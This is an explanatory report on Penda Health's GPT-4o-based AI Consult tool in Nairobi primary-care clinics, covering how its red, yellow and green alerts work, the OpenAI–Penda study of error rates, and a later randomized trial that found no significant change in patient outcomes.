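# AI Consult at Penda Health: a language-model safety check in Nairobi clinics, and what the studies of it found

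## The clinics and how AI Consult works

AI Consult is a software tool that checks a clinician's notes for possible mistakes while the patient is still in the clinic. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, built the tool into its medical-record software using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model. A large language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that generates text in response to written instructions. AI Consult comments on the notes, and the clinician decides what to do about each comment. It does not write prescriptions or order tests.

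Staff of Penda and OpenAI evaluated the tool together in early 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported that clinicians who had it made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. A later randomized trial, sponsored by the global health nonprofit PATH, tracked patients' outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change in those outcomes.

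### Penda Health and its clinicians

Penda began in 2012 as a social enterprise. It now has 16 clinics, 15 in Nairobi County and one in neighbouring Kiambu. Most are in low- and middle-income parts of Nairobi. The clinics are open 24 hours a day, have their own laboratories and pharmacies, and together receive more than 1,000 visits a day.

The people who see these patients are mainly clinical officers, and Penda employs more than 100 of them. Clinical officers, who are not physicians, train for three years and complete a one-year supervised internship, after which they may diagnose and prescribe independently. Kenya relies on them because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told the American broadcaster NPR that her team may see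 five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to turn to (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

That pace, across every age group and type of illness, leaves room for error. Korom and colleagues cite earlier Kenyan research that found low adherence to national guidelines at several levels of the health system, with missed second illnesses, late diagnoses and too many antibiotics. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians read 1,469 Penda records from mid-2024 and found a safety concern in 37% of the notes written before any AI advice, most often an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians had asked the software for help in all of these visits, so the cases may have been harder than average.

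### From reminders to a button

Since 2017, Penda's clinicians have documented visits in Easy Clinic, a cloud-hosted electronic medical record (EMR). In 2019 and 2020, Penda added decision trees to the EMR that produced reminders for some common conditions. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines at Penda rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the rise cannot be attributed to the reminders alone. The reminders also only helped with conditions for which someone had written a decision tree, and Penda still saw weaknesses in history-taking, diagnosis and the management of patients.

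Penda released AI Consult v1 in February 2024. The clinician clicked a button in the EMR and chose one of several prompts: a full consultation of several paragraphs, a one-paragraph summary, a management plan or, from September 2024, a rating of the documentation. The software sent the prompt and the visit's data, stripped of identifiers, to GPT-4o, and the reply appeared in a text box. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases on a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 replies a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not judge the last for lack of notes. The team found none harmful, but physicians in the larger review later found harmful advice in some v1 replies.

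Getting clinicians to press the button was harder. Obong'o and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, followed v1 across all the clinics from February to October 2024. Use climbed from 4% to 47% of consultations over those eight months, but over the whole period it came to only 56,050 of 258,106, or 21.7%. From July to September, according to the safety review by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians used it in 46.8% of consultations, with wide differences between clinics: in September the share was 80.6% at Kangemi and 40.7% at Umoja 2. (Korom and colleagues put v1 adoption at about 60% of visits, without giving a date.)

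Obong'o and colleagues also drew on interviews and focus groups with 42 staff, 26 of them clinical officers. Staff valued the tool as a way to improve care and as a learning aid, and their confidence in it grew over time. Whether they used it depended partly on how complex a case seemed. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told Time magazine that clinicians did not always have time to read the text or felt they did not need the guidance.

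The second reason is more troubling for a tool meant to catch errors, because a clinician who has unknowingly overlooked something has no reason to press a button. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that overconfident clinicians are liable to underuse a system that waits for a request, and recommended that developers look for alternatives.

### What happens during a visit

Penda introduced AI Consult v2, which the trial report calls AI Consult 2.0, in January 2025. It runs without the clinician having to request it. When the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record and moves to another field, the EMR calls GPT-4o in the background, and the clinician can keep working.

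Each call opens a new conversation with the model and has two parts. One is a fixed set of instructions for that stage of the visit. The other is the patient's data so far, without name or other identifiers. The calls grow as the visit proceeds, as the prompts that Korom and colleagues published show:

| Part of the record | What it adds to the call | Examples that the prompt classes as red |
|---|---|---|
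| Vital signs and chief complaint | Age, sex, pregnancy status, vital signs, complaint | All vital signs missing; severe headache with blood pressure of 180/110 |
| Clinical notes | History and physical examination | High fever and severe headache in a child, with no check for signs of meningitis |
| Investigations | Tests and their results | A stool test, and no heart tests, for severe chest pain |
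| Diagnosis | The clinician's diagnosis | Signs of a kidney infection recorded as a simple bladder infection |
| Treatment | Medicines and referrals | No rehydration for a severely dehydrated child |

The instructions define green, yellow and red for the relevant stage and give worked examples of each, a technique called few-shot prompting. They also include local knowledge that a general model might lack. The treatment prompt summarizes World Health Organization guidance on dehydration in young children and names the first-line drugs for urinary infections in Kenya. It also notes that Zefcolin, whose name resembles that of an antibiotic, is a cough syrup. The investigations prompt warns against marking down a clinician for omitting tests that only a larger hospital would do.

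The model must use all this to return exactly one colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. A green result appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a ringing bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical concerns, brings up a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician may then leave the entry unchanged. If the clinician changes it, the software runs the check again, and a corrected problem usually comes back yellow or green. Penda calls a visit "left in red" when the last response in at least one category was red. Penda can also run the tool in shadow mode, in which the software logs every response but shows none of them to the clinician.

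During the early 2025 rollout, the tool returned 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, or about 7.5 per visit. Each call starts afresh, so the model has no record of the advice it gave a few minutes earlier. That may be one reason a clinician complained in Penda's survey that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management."

### An unnecessary antibiotic

Korom and colleagues illustrate the tool with a visit by a 17-month-old child who weighed 11.5 kg. The child had received treatment for vomiting the day before. The vomiting had stopped, but the mother reported several watery stools since the morning, with mucus but no blood. The child had no fever or sign of dehydration, and a stool sample showed no red blood cells or parasites under the microscope. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis, prescribed oral rehydration salts and told the mother to continue with zinc tablets. The plan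 also included metronidazole, a drug that acts against certain bacteria and parasites, three times a day for five days.

The response was red. The stated reason was that metronidazole is not indicated for uncomplicated gastroenteritis without an identified protozoal infection (one caused by single-celled parasites), so the child would take an unnecessary antibiotic. The suggested action was to stop the metronidazole, continue the salts and zinc, monitor the child's hydration and teach the caregiver which signs of dehydration need medical attention.

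The clinician removed the metronidazole. The final note also included instructions for the mother to keep breastfeeding and to give 115 ml of rehydration solution after every loose stool. That dose is 10 ml per kilogram, the amount in the treatment prompt for a child without dehydration, although the alert contained no figure. The clinician may have known the rule already and written it down when reviewing the plan again.

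The alert was based entirely on what had been typed into the patient's record. If the clinician hadn't entered the stool test result, the model would have had much less basis for flagging the drug as unnecessary. Clinicians can also clear some alerts by typing more, without changing the patient's treatment. The trial version let them copy parts of the suggestions into their notes, so the quality of the notes is an uncertain guide to the quality of the care.

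### Fixing the timing and the alerts

Penda first planned for v2 to call the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the next steps, and taking them back in front of the patient was awkward. After several attempts, Penda decided to call the model when the clinician leaves a field in the notes, since by then the notes contain enough to be meaningful and the clinician can still change course.

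The new trigger could cause a loop of pop-ups. If a red alert about the vital signs appeared while a clinician was still writing the clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes. The software then sent the unfinished notes to the model, which could return another red alert. Engineers fixed this by excluding acknowledgements from the events that trigger a call to the model.

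Repeated false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss warnings without reading them. Early versions of AI Consult returned red for many gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues write that the gaps were real, but that filling them all would have required too drastic a change in how Penda's clinicians take notes. Penda therefore rewrote the prompt to loosen the threshold. The published prompt rules out a red for missing side issues, such as the sexual history of a patient with a mild sore throat. Penda stayed strict on vital signs because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them.

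Thresholds set in words are imprecise, and the published prompt for vital signs also contradicts itself. It first classes a breathing complaint as yellow if no respiratory rate or oxygen level was recorded, but later classes the same omission as red. A worked example of a child with a cough follows the stricter rule. The colour a clinician sees in such a case depends on which rule the model follows.

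Penda also had to improve the display. At first it had only the red pop-up, which meant AI Consult couldn't raise a moderate concern without interrupting the clinician, so Penda added the yellow bell. The display also didn't show when a check had found no problems. Clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming, until Penda added the green tick.

Some problems appeared only in the first month of use in the clinics. Penda staff who sat in with clinicians saw that responses were arriving late, because many clinics were calling the model at once. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) also mentions calls that fired inconsistently and alerts about missing blood pressure in children, which Penda does not routinely measure. The published prompt now states that blood pressure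 is not expected in children under 12. Some clinicians usually typed up a visit afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicines. Software changes could not fix this, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

### Which model it runs on

Penda also chose the model for its speed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, do better on difficult medical questions, but they take longer, and Penda judged that clinicians would not use advice that came late. GPT-4o was fast, followed the examples in a prompt well, and was cheap, costing an average of US$0.04 per patient in the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance. According to the trial report by Agweyu and colleagues, OpenAI offered this support after Penda had chosen OpenAI's model.

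The published accounts differ on which version of the model AI Consult used. OpenAI describes the model behind the early 2025 rollout as GPT-4o from August 2024, while the trial report specifies a "May 2025 release". The trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April 2025, so a model released in May cannot have served all of them. Either the clinics changed versions partway through, which the report does not mention, or the date is a mistake. The difference could matter because the same prompt can produce different alerts in different versions.

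Penda was still using AI Consult in 2026. Njeri told NPR about a recent visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who seemed to have just a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and recommended checking his heart. Njeri heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. NPR names only GPT-4o, the model used in the trial, and it is unclear whether Penda has since moved to a newer one. In principle, switching is simple because AI Consult uses a general model and a written prompt, with no special training. But Penda tuned its thresholds by watching how GPT-4o responded to particular wordings, so it would have to check them again with any new model.

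## The OpenAI–Penda study of nearly 40,000 visits

When Penda introduced AI Consult v2 at the end of January 2025, it gave the tool to only half of its clinicians. OpenAI and Penda compared the two groups and released the results that July. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. An error was counted when a physician gave a low grade to the written record of a visit. Much of the doubt about the result comes from this definition, and most of the rest comes from the coaching that only one group received.

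### How the study compared the groups

Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. It did this separately within each of 15 clinics, because the clinics serve different kinds of patients. It left out the Kiambu clinic because the study was approved only for Nairobi County. A few clinicians quit before the rollout began, leaving 57 with the tool and 49 without it. For the 49, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, so Korom and colleagues could see which alerts these clinicians would have received.

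During an induction period from 30 January to 28 February, clinicians had some initial training and got used to the tool while Penda was still adjusting it. The headline results come from the main period, 1 March to 18 April. The analysis kept each clinician in their assigned group, whether or not they paid attention to the alerts.

Penda recorded 87,931 visits over the two periods. Korom and colleagues excluded dental and telemedicine visits, as well as those in which clinicians write little in the record, such as over-the-counter purchases. Of the 52,409 that remained, 40,745 involved patients who had agreed to research use of their data. In 1,166 of these, the patient saw clinicians from both groups, mostly at a change of shift. Excluding these left 39,579 visits, 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without. The abstract gives the total as 39,849. OpenAI reports 20,859 visits with the tool,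 which would produce exactly that total, so someone probably swapped two digits. The discrepancy does not affect the error rates, which come from a sample.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the records of the 5,666 visits in the sample. They did not know which group a visit belonged to or that the study concerned an AI tool. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. For treatment, prescribing an antibiotic with a needlessly broad range earned a 2, and prescribing one with no recorded reason earned a 1.

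### The error rates

| Part of the visit | Fall in errors, main period (95% confidence interval) | Number needed to treat | Fall in errors, induction period (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) |
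| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) |

The falls in error rates are relative risk reductions, calculated by dividing the error rate with the tool by the rate without it and subtracting the result from 1. They don't show how common the errors were, but the number needed to treat gives an idea of this. It is the number of visits the tool has to cover for one fewer visit to contain an error.

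With the tool, there was one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, which lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points. If that is a 16% reduction, the rate was near 35% without the tool and near 29% with it. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so this would mean about 22,000 fewer visits with a diagnostic error each year. The same arithmetic for treatment implies an error rate of about 57% without the tool and 49% with it, or about 29,000 fewer visits with a treatment error each year.

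These rates are very high. In *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from UCSF CODEX, a University of California group that works on diagnosis, the physician Blen Gebremeskel argued that the unusually high baseline and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. A high baseline raises the absolute reduction, though not by itself the relative one, so the 22,000 and 29,000 figures depend directly on the baseline. Both would probably be smaller under a stricter definition of error.

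A 95% confidence interval is a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, and researchers call the result not statistically significant. The interval for investigations is only just above zero. It also doesn't account for the similarity between visits to the same clinician, which means they carry less information than the same number of unrelated visits. When Korom and colleagues allowed for this and for differences between clinics and patients, the effects on diagnosis (16.8%) and treatment (12.2%) hardly changed. The effect on history fell to 25.3%, and the effect on investigations, at 9.8%, was no longer statistically significant.

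### Coaching and the "left in red" rate

At first, clinicians with the tool left 35–40% of their visits in red, roughly the same share as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so they worried that clinicians were missing or ignoring them. According to OpenAI, many clinicians did not yet know how important a red alert was.

In March Penda began a campaign to change this, with the left-in-red rate as its main measure. Branch managers and a "peer champion" at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached colleagues individually. Training sessions covered real visits in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Penda told each clinician in the group their left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers they fell into. Many had expected to rank differently. Penda's leaders recognized clinicians and clinics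 that used the tool well.

The rate in this group dropped to 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the other group. Some of the best performers reached zero. Among the clinicians with the highest rates, the rate rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged.

The physicians' grades give some support for treating a lower rate as a sign of better work. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits whose last response on diagnosis was red, 35.3% of those that ended yellow and 20.5% of those that ended green. For treatment, the figures were 68.1%, 54.0% and 33.6%. Even a green response on treatment was weak reassurance, since physicians still found an error in about a third of those visits. For investigations, the colours were no guide, because the error rate was about 30% whichever one the clinician last saw.

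At the start of the study, 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool got a red alert on the first check in at least one category. By the end, the share had fallen to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. That may well be true, but clinicians could also have learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts.

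The campaign makes it hard to tell how much of the main result is due to the tool. Penda coached and ranked only the clinicians who had the tool, so the study compares the tool plus coaching with neither. Discussing needless antibiotics with a colleague every week might improve prescribing without any software, and so might knowing that managers are watching a score. The induction period comes closest to testing the tool without the coaching, and the effects on diagnosis and treatment in that period were small and not significant.

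Korom and colleagues interpret the difference between the periods as evidence that coaching works, and they present coaching as a necessary part of introducing such a tool. That is a reasonable position for a clinic manager, who would adopt the tool and the coaching together. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coaching, because in February the software was also slow and its prompts were changing. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the effect on investigations was larger before the coaching began. To separate the effect of coaching from that of the improved software, Penda would have needed to coach both groups on the same kinds of error, or to give a third group the tool without coaching.

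### Longer visits and clinicians' opinions

Clinicians with the tool spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. The groups took about the same time over visits with few calls to the model, and the gap widened as the number of calls rose, which fits Korom and colleagues' view that clinicians used the extra time to deal with alerts. Among visits of equal length, the group with the tool still made fewer treatment errors, though that comparison relied on a language model's grades. The extra time is a substantial burden for a busy clinic, and the researchers acknowledge a trade-off between quality and time that needs more study.

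Clinicians mostly liked the tool. In an anonymous survey at the end of the study, every respondent who had used it thought it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Only 36 of the 57 clinicians in the group with the tool responded, though, and the other 21 may have liked it less. Among the respondents, 58% were "somewhat satisfied" and 42% were "very satisfied." One wrote that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead." Another complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

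### What happened to the patients

Penda routinely phones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they are. Of those it reached, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 23% of the time (p = 0.234), far above the usual cut-off of 5%. Unplanned return visits to Penda were about equally common, at 6.0% with the tool and 6.2% without it.

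These figures are weak evidence either way. Penda got no answer by phone from about 60% of patients in each group, and those who answered may differ from the rest. Korom and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and note that the study was too small to detect a difference of this size and that the follow-up was short.

Another finding casts doubt on one of the study's measures, whether patients sought care outside Penda after their visit. Among patients who received a medicine the physicians judged inappropriate, 7.9% did so, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The researchers suggest that patients go elsewhere when they feel their need for medicine has not been met, whether or not they needed any. If so, a clinician who correctly refuses an antibiotic could look worse on this measure than one who prescribes it.

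Penda's staff also filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven from the group with the tool and five from the group without it. There was one death in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without the tool. In shadow mode, AI Consult had returned several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the induction period. The tool had issued red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but alerts did not always appear then, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

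The reviewers judged that alerts might have prevented or reduced harm in six of the 12 cases, three in each group, if clinicians had seen and followed them. In three more, all in the group with the tool, AI Consult missed the problem: a child misdiagnosed with a peptic ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection. In the last three cases, the notes held too little information or the patient left early. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but the reporting system depends on staff noticing and reporting problems. Bad advice that led to a wasted test or a mildly unsuitable drug would probably go unreported.

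### Graded notes are not care

Because the study has so little evidence from patients, its case for AI Consult rests on the grades, which physicians gave after reading visit notes, without seeing the patients. They scored the history on the "thoroughness of the documentation", not on clinical reasoning, so a clinician who asked all the right questions but typed two lines would score badly. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill such gaps, and by the end of the study those who had it wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters compared with 490 for those without it. Part of the 31.8% fall in history errors, the largest effect in the study, must therefore come from changes in what clinicians wrote down.

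The other grades depend on the notes as well. Suppose a clinician sees pus on a child's tonsils and prescribes an antibiotic but doesn't record the pus. A grader would find no documented reason for the drug and mark an error. If an alert had led the clinician to record the pus, the grader would not mark that error, but the child would get the same antibiotic. The study can't show how often this happened.

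Besides writing better notes, clinicians removed drugs from some prescriptions after an alert, as with the metronidazole for the 17-month-old, and the share of visits with an inappropriate medicine fell from 59.4% to 52.3%. But other decisions that matter to patients changed little. Inappropriate use of antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 21.9%, which was not a significant change. Wrong doses did not become less common, and neither did missing secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia, although the tool's diagnosis prompt asks for a red alert when a clinician leaves one out. The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues also found that notes were graded higher but patients' outcomes did not change significantly.

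Physicians often disagreed about what was an error. Two of them independently graded 1,387 of the visits, and Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means graders agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for investigations, which is usually called fair agreement. If about half of visits contain a treatment error, chance alone gives about 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.22 corresponds to roughly 61%. On that estimate, two trained physicians reading the same notes would disagree about whether the treatment was wrong in nearly four visits in ten.

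The graders' disagreement is less damaging than it sounds, because they didn't know which group a visit came from, and random disagreement tends to hide a real difference between groups rather than create a false one. But it makes the absolute error rates uncertain, and a tendency the graders share, such as a preference for fuller notes, could still bias the comparison.

Korom and colleagues replied that they had trained the graders and given them model answers for every score. They also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the notes with the same instructions. For history, diagnosis and treatment, the models agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with each other. Their grades generally showed larger benefits than the physicians' did, with treatment errors falling by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's grades and 19.1% in o3's. One explanation the researchers offer is Goodhart's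 law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians had revised their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and other OpenAI models then graded those notes. After adjustment for clinicians, clinics and patients, the reduction in treatment errors by GPT-4.1's grades shrank to 12.8%, close to the physicians' figure.

### Funding and outside opinion

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician graders and took part in the analysis and writing. Of the 18 authors, ten work for Penda, seven work for OpenAI and one is from Nairobi County. Random assignment and blind grading limit how much anyone's hopes could have influenced the grades, but people with a stake in the results still chose what to grade and what to put in the headline.

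*AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* (Park, 2025) quoted Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who welcomed a test on thousands of real patients after so many studies of old data: "This is what I was waiting for." Ethan Goh of Stanford was more guarded, telling Park that the signal would become more real as other places replicated the findings. The OpenAI–Penda paper thanks both men for commenting on it before publication. Despite the doubts about the size of the effect, Gebremeskel thought the study's real value was as a practical guide to introducing AI in a working clinic.

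Korom told Park that the findings had changed what Penda expected as its standard of care, and that it "probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." The Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu was more cautious. In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026), he recalled the excitement over the 16% and 13% figures and warned against "premature celebration." Korom and colleagues have published their analysis code but, for privacy reasons, not the patient records, so outside researchers can inspect the method but cannot regrade the notes.

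## The randomized trial of patient outcomes

On 22 April 2025, four days after Penda's split rollout of AI Consult v2 ended, Agweyu and colleagues began a randomized trial of the tool in all 16 clinics. Physicians graded notes again, but the main outcome was whether a patient's treatment failed in the following two weeks. The OpenAI–Penda study had provided only weak evidence about patient outcomes. By 16 July the trial had enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

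### Who ran the trial

PATH sponsored the trial and the Gates Foundation funded it. Researchers from the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust Research Programme, a medical research centre in Nairobi, worked on it with the University of Birmingham and Keprecon, a Kenyan organization that studies child health. PATH (2025) announced the trial that March and hoped to learn whether AI could reduce missed diagnoses and unnecessary repeat visits.

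This time OpenAI had no part in the design, analysis or writing, though it had given Penda credits and advice that helped it develop the tool. Penda was more closely involved through Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, who led the OpenAI–Penda study. Both helped design the trial and hold stock options in Penda. The three people who planned and ran the statistical analysis came from the Kenyan research organizations and Birmingham. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and a co-author, declared no competing interest but told NPR he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world.

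### How the trial worked

The trial's statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same EMR with the tool switched off. This is a cluster-randomized trial, in which all of a clinician's patients belong to the same group. Assigning patients individually would not have worked, because clinicians would have carried what they learned from alerts over to patients in the comparison group. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts.

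Research assistants recruited patients at the clinics. They excluded patients who came for routine wellness visits, needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, or could not be phoned later. Of the patients in the final analysis, 61% were between 18 and 55 and 1.5% were over 55.

The assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and kept trying those who did not answer. They lost touch with 90 patients, under 1%, whereas about 60% of patients in the OpenAI–Penda study never answered. Sixty-one of the 90 were in the group with the tool and 29 were in the other group. Neither the patients nor the callers knew which group each patient had been in.

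Treatment failure meant any of the following within 14 days:

- a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms
- an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care
- a safety event, such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription, a delayed referral or death

Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases. Two of them independently read a summary of each reported event, without knowing the patient's group, and decided whether it met the definition and was related to the original complaint. If they could not agree, a third decided.

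Under the definition, a return visit for a lingering cough counts the same as a death. The definition also seems to cover only visible problems, because the panel started from reported events. A needless antibiotic would probably not count if the patient felt fine afterwards. That would explain why treatment failed for only 2% of patients in clinics where, a few months earlier, physicians had found treatment errors in about half of visits.

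### A result that changes direction

After excluding patients who withdrew, could not be reached or saw more than one clinician, Agweyu and colleagues analysed 9,347. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 in the group with the tool and 94 of the 4,654 in the group without it. They compared the groups with an odds ratio:

odds = patients with a treatment failure / patients without one

odds ratio = odds with the tool / odds without the tool

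The odds of failure were 102/4,591, or 0.0222, with the tool and 94/4,560, or 0.0206, without it, which gives an odds ratio of 1.08. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means more failures with the tool.

The published odds ratio is 0.77, which instead suggests lower odds of failure with the tool. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, so the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The odds ratio is adjusted using a statistical model that gives each clinic and each clinician a separate underlying failure rate, then estimates the tool's effect beyond those rates.

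The likeliest reason for the reversal is that patients in the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Zimmerman 1,088 and 401. In the OpenAI–Penda study, Penda had split the clinicians within each clinic, but Agweyu and colleagues do not mention doing so. If the tool happened to be used more in clinics where more patients return or get worse anyway, the raw totals would make it look bad. Two invented clinics show how:

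| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

In this example the tool prevents a quarter of failures in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool than without it. Differences between clinicians could cause the same reversal, for instance if a few busy clinicians with the tool had unusually many failures. The trial report does not discuss the reversal or give failure counts for each group at each clinic, so readers cannot check which explanation is right.

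The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because the raw one mixes the tool's effect with the effect of where it was used. But the evidence of benefit is weak, because there were only 196 failures in all and the direction of the effect depends on the adjustment. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", which is the adjusted odds ratio expressed as a percentage. That figure doesn't show that more patients had treatment failures in the group with the tool.

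Other analyses gave similar estimates. When the researchers also adjusted for the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the clinician's experience, the odds ratio was 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). In another model, the average effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. That model's estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not independent confirmations, because this kind of model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, especially where there are few events.

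### How many patients a trial would need

A trial's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the treatment has an effect of a given size. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 80% power to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which they calculated would take 9,000 patients.

A halving was a lot to expect from a tool that comments on notes. The standard formula shows how quickly the required number grows for smaller effects. For 80% power and the usual 5% cut-off, the number of patients in each group is roughly

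n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients. The trial's planners also allowed for 10% of patients dropping out and multiplied by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to resemble each other. With the same allowances, the formula gives these totals for both groups together:

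| Fall in treatment failure | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | about 7,700 |
| 2% to 1.5% | about 36,000 |
| 2% to 1.74% | about 142,000 |

The last row shows a 13% reduction in failures, the same as the reduction in treatment errors in the OpenAI–Penda study. If failures fell only in proportion to errors, a trial of this size would almost certainly fail to detect the reduction. Even if the failure rate fell to 1.5%, the trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of a significant result.

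Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failures "are just too rare in primary care." NPR does not give the size of that difference. The trial report has a similar figure, more than 100,000, for detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death. That estimate came from Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, two outside academics whom PATH hired to work out what extending the trial would take. PATH and its partners decided against an extension.

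Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a failure rate of 2% in the group without the tool, and the rate was 2.0%, but they overestimated how much the tool might change it. Yet they partly blame the low precision on a failure rate that was "lower than anticipated."

Hospitalizations and deaths were even rarer, with 33 during the trial, including six deaths. Reviewers attributed none to the tool. Among the patients analysed, 14 with the tool and 17 without it were hospitalized or died. With so few events, the trial could have missed a rare but serious harm or a rare benefit.

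### Better notes, much the same care

The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the note. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the graders did not know which clinicians had used AI. As in the earlier study, though, they graded the notes rather than the care itself.

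Agweyu and colleagues also checked how clinicians handled a few specific conditions, and found little sign of better care:

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever: antibiotics correctly given or withheld | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
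| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Young children diagnosed with malnutrition | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Patients classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

The fever and malnutrition groups were too small to show a moderate improvement. The blood pressure groups were much larger, and AI Consult has strict standards for recording vital signs, but clinicians with the tool diagnosed slightly fewer cases.

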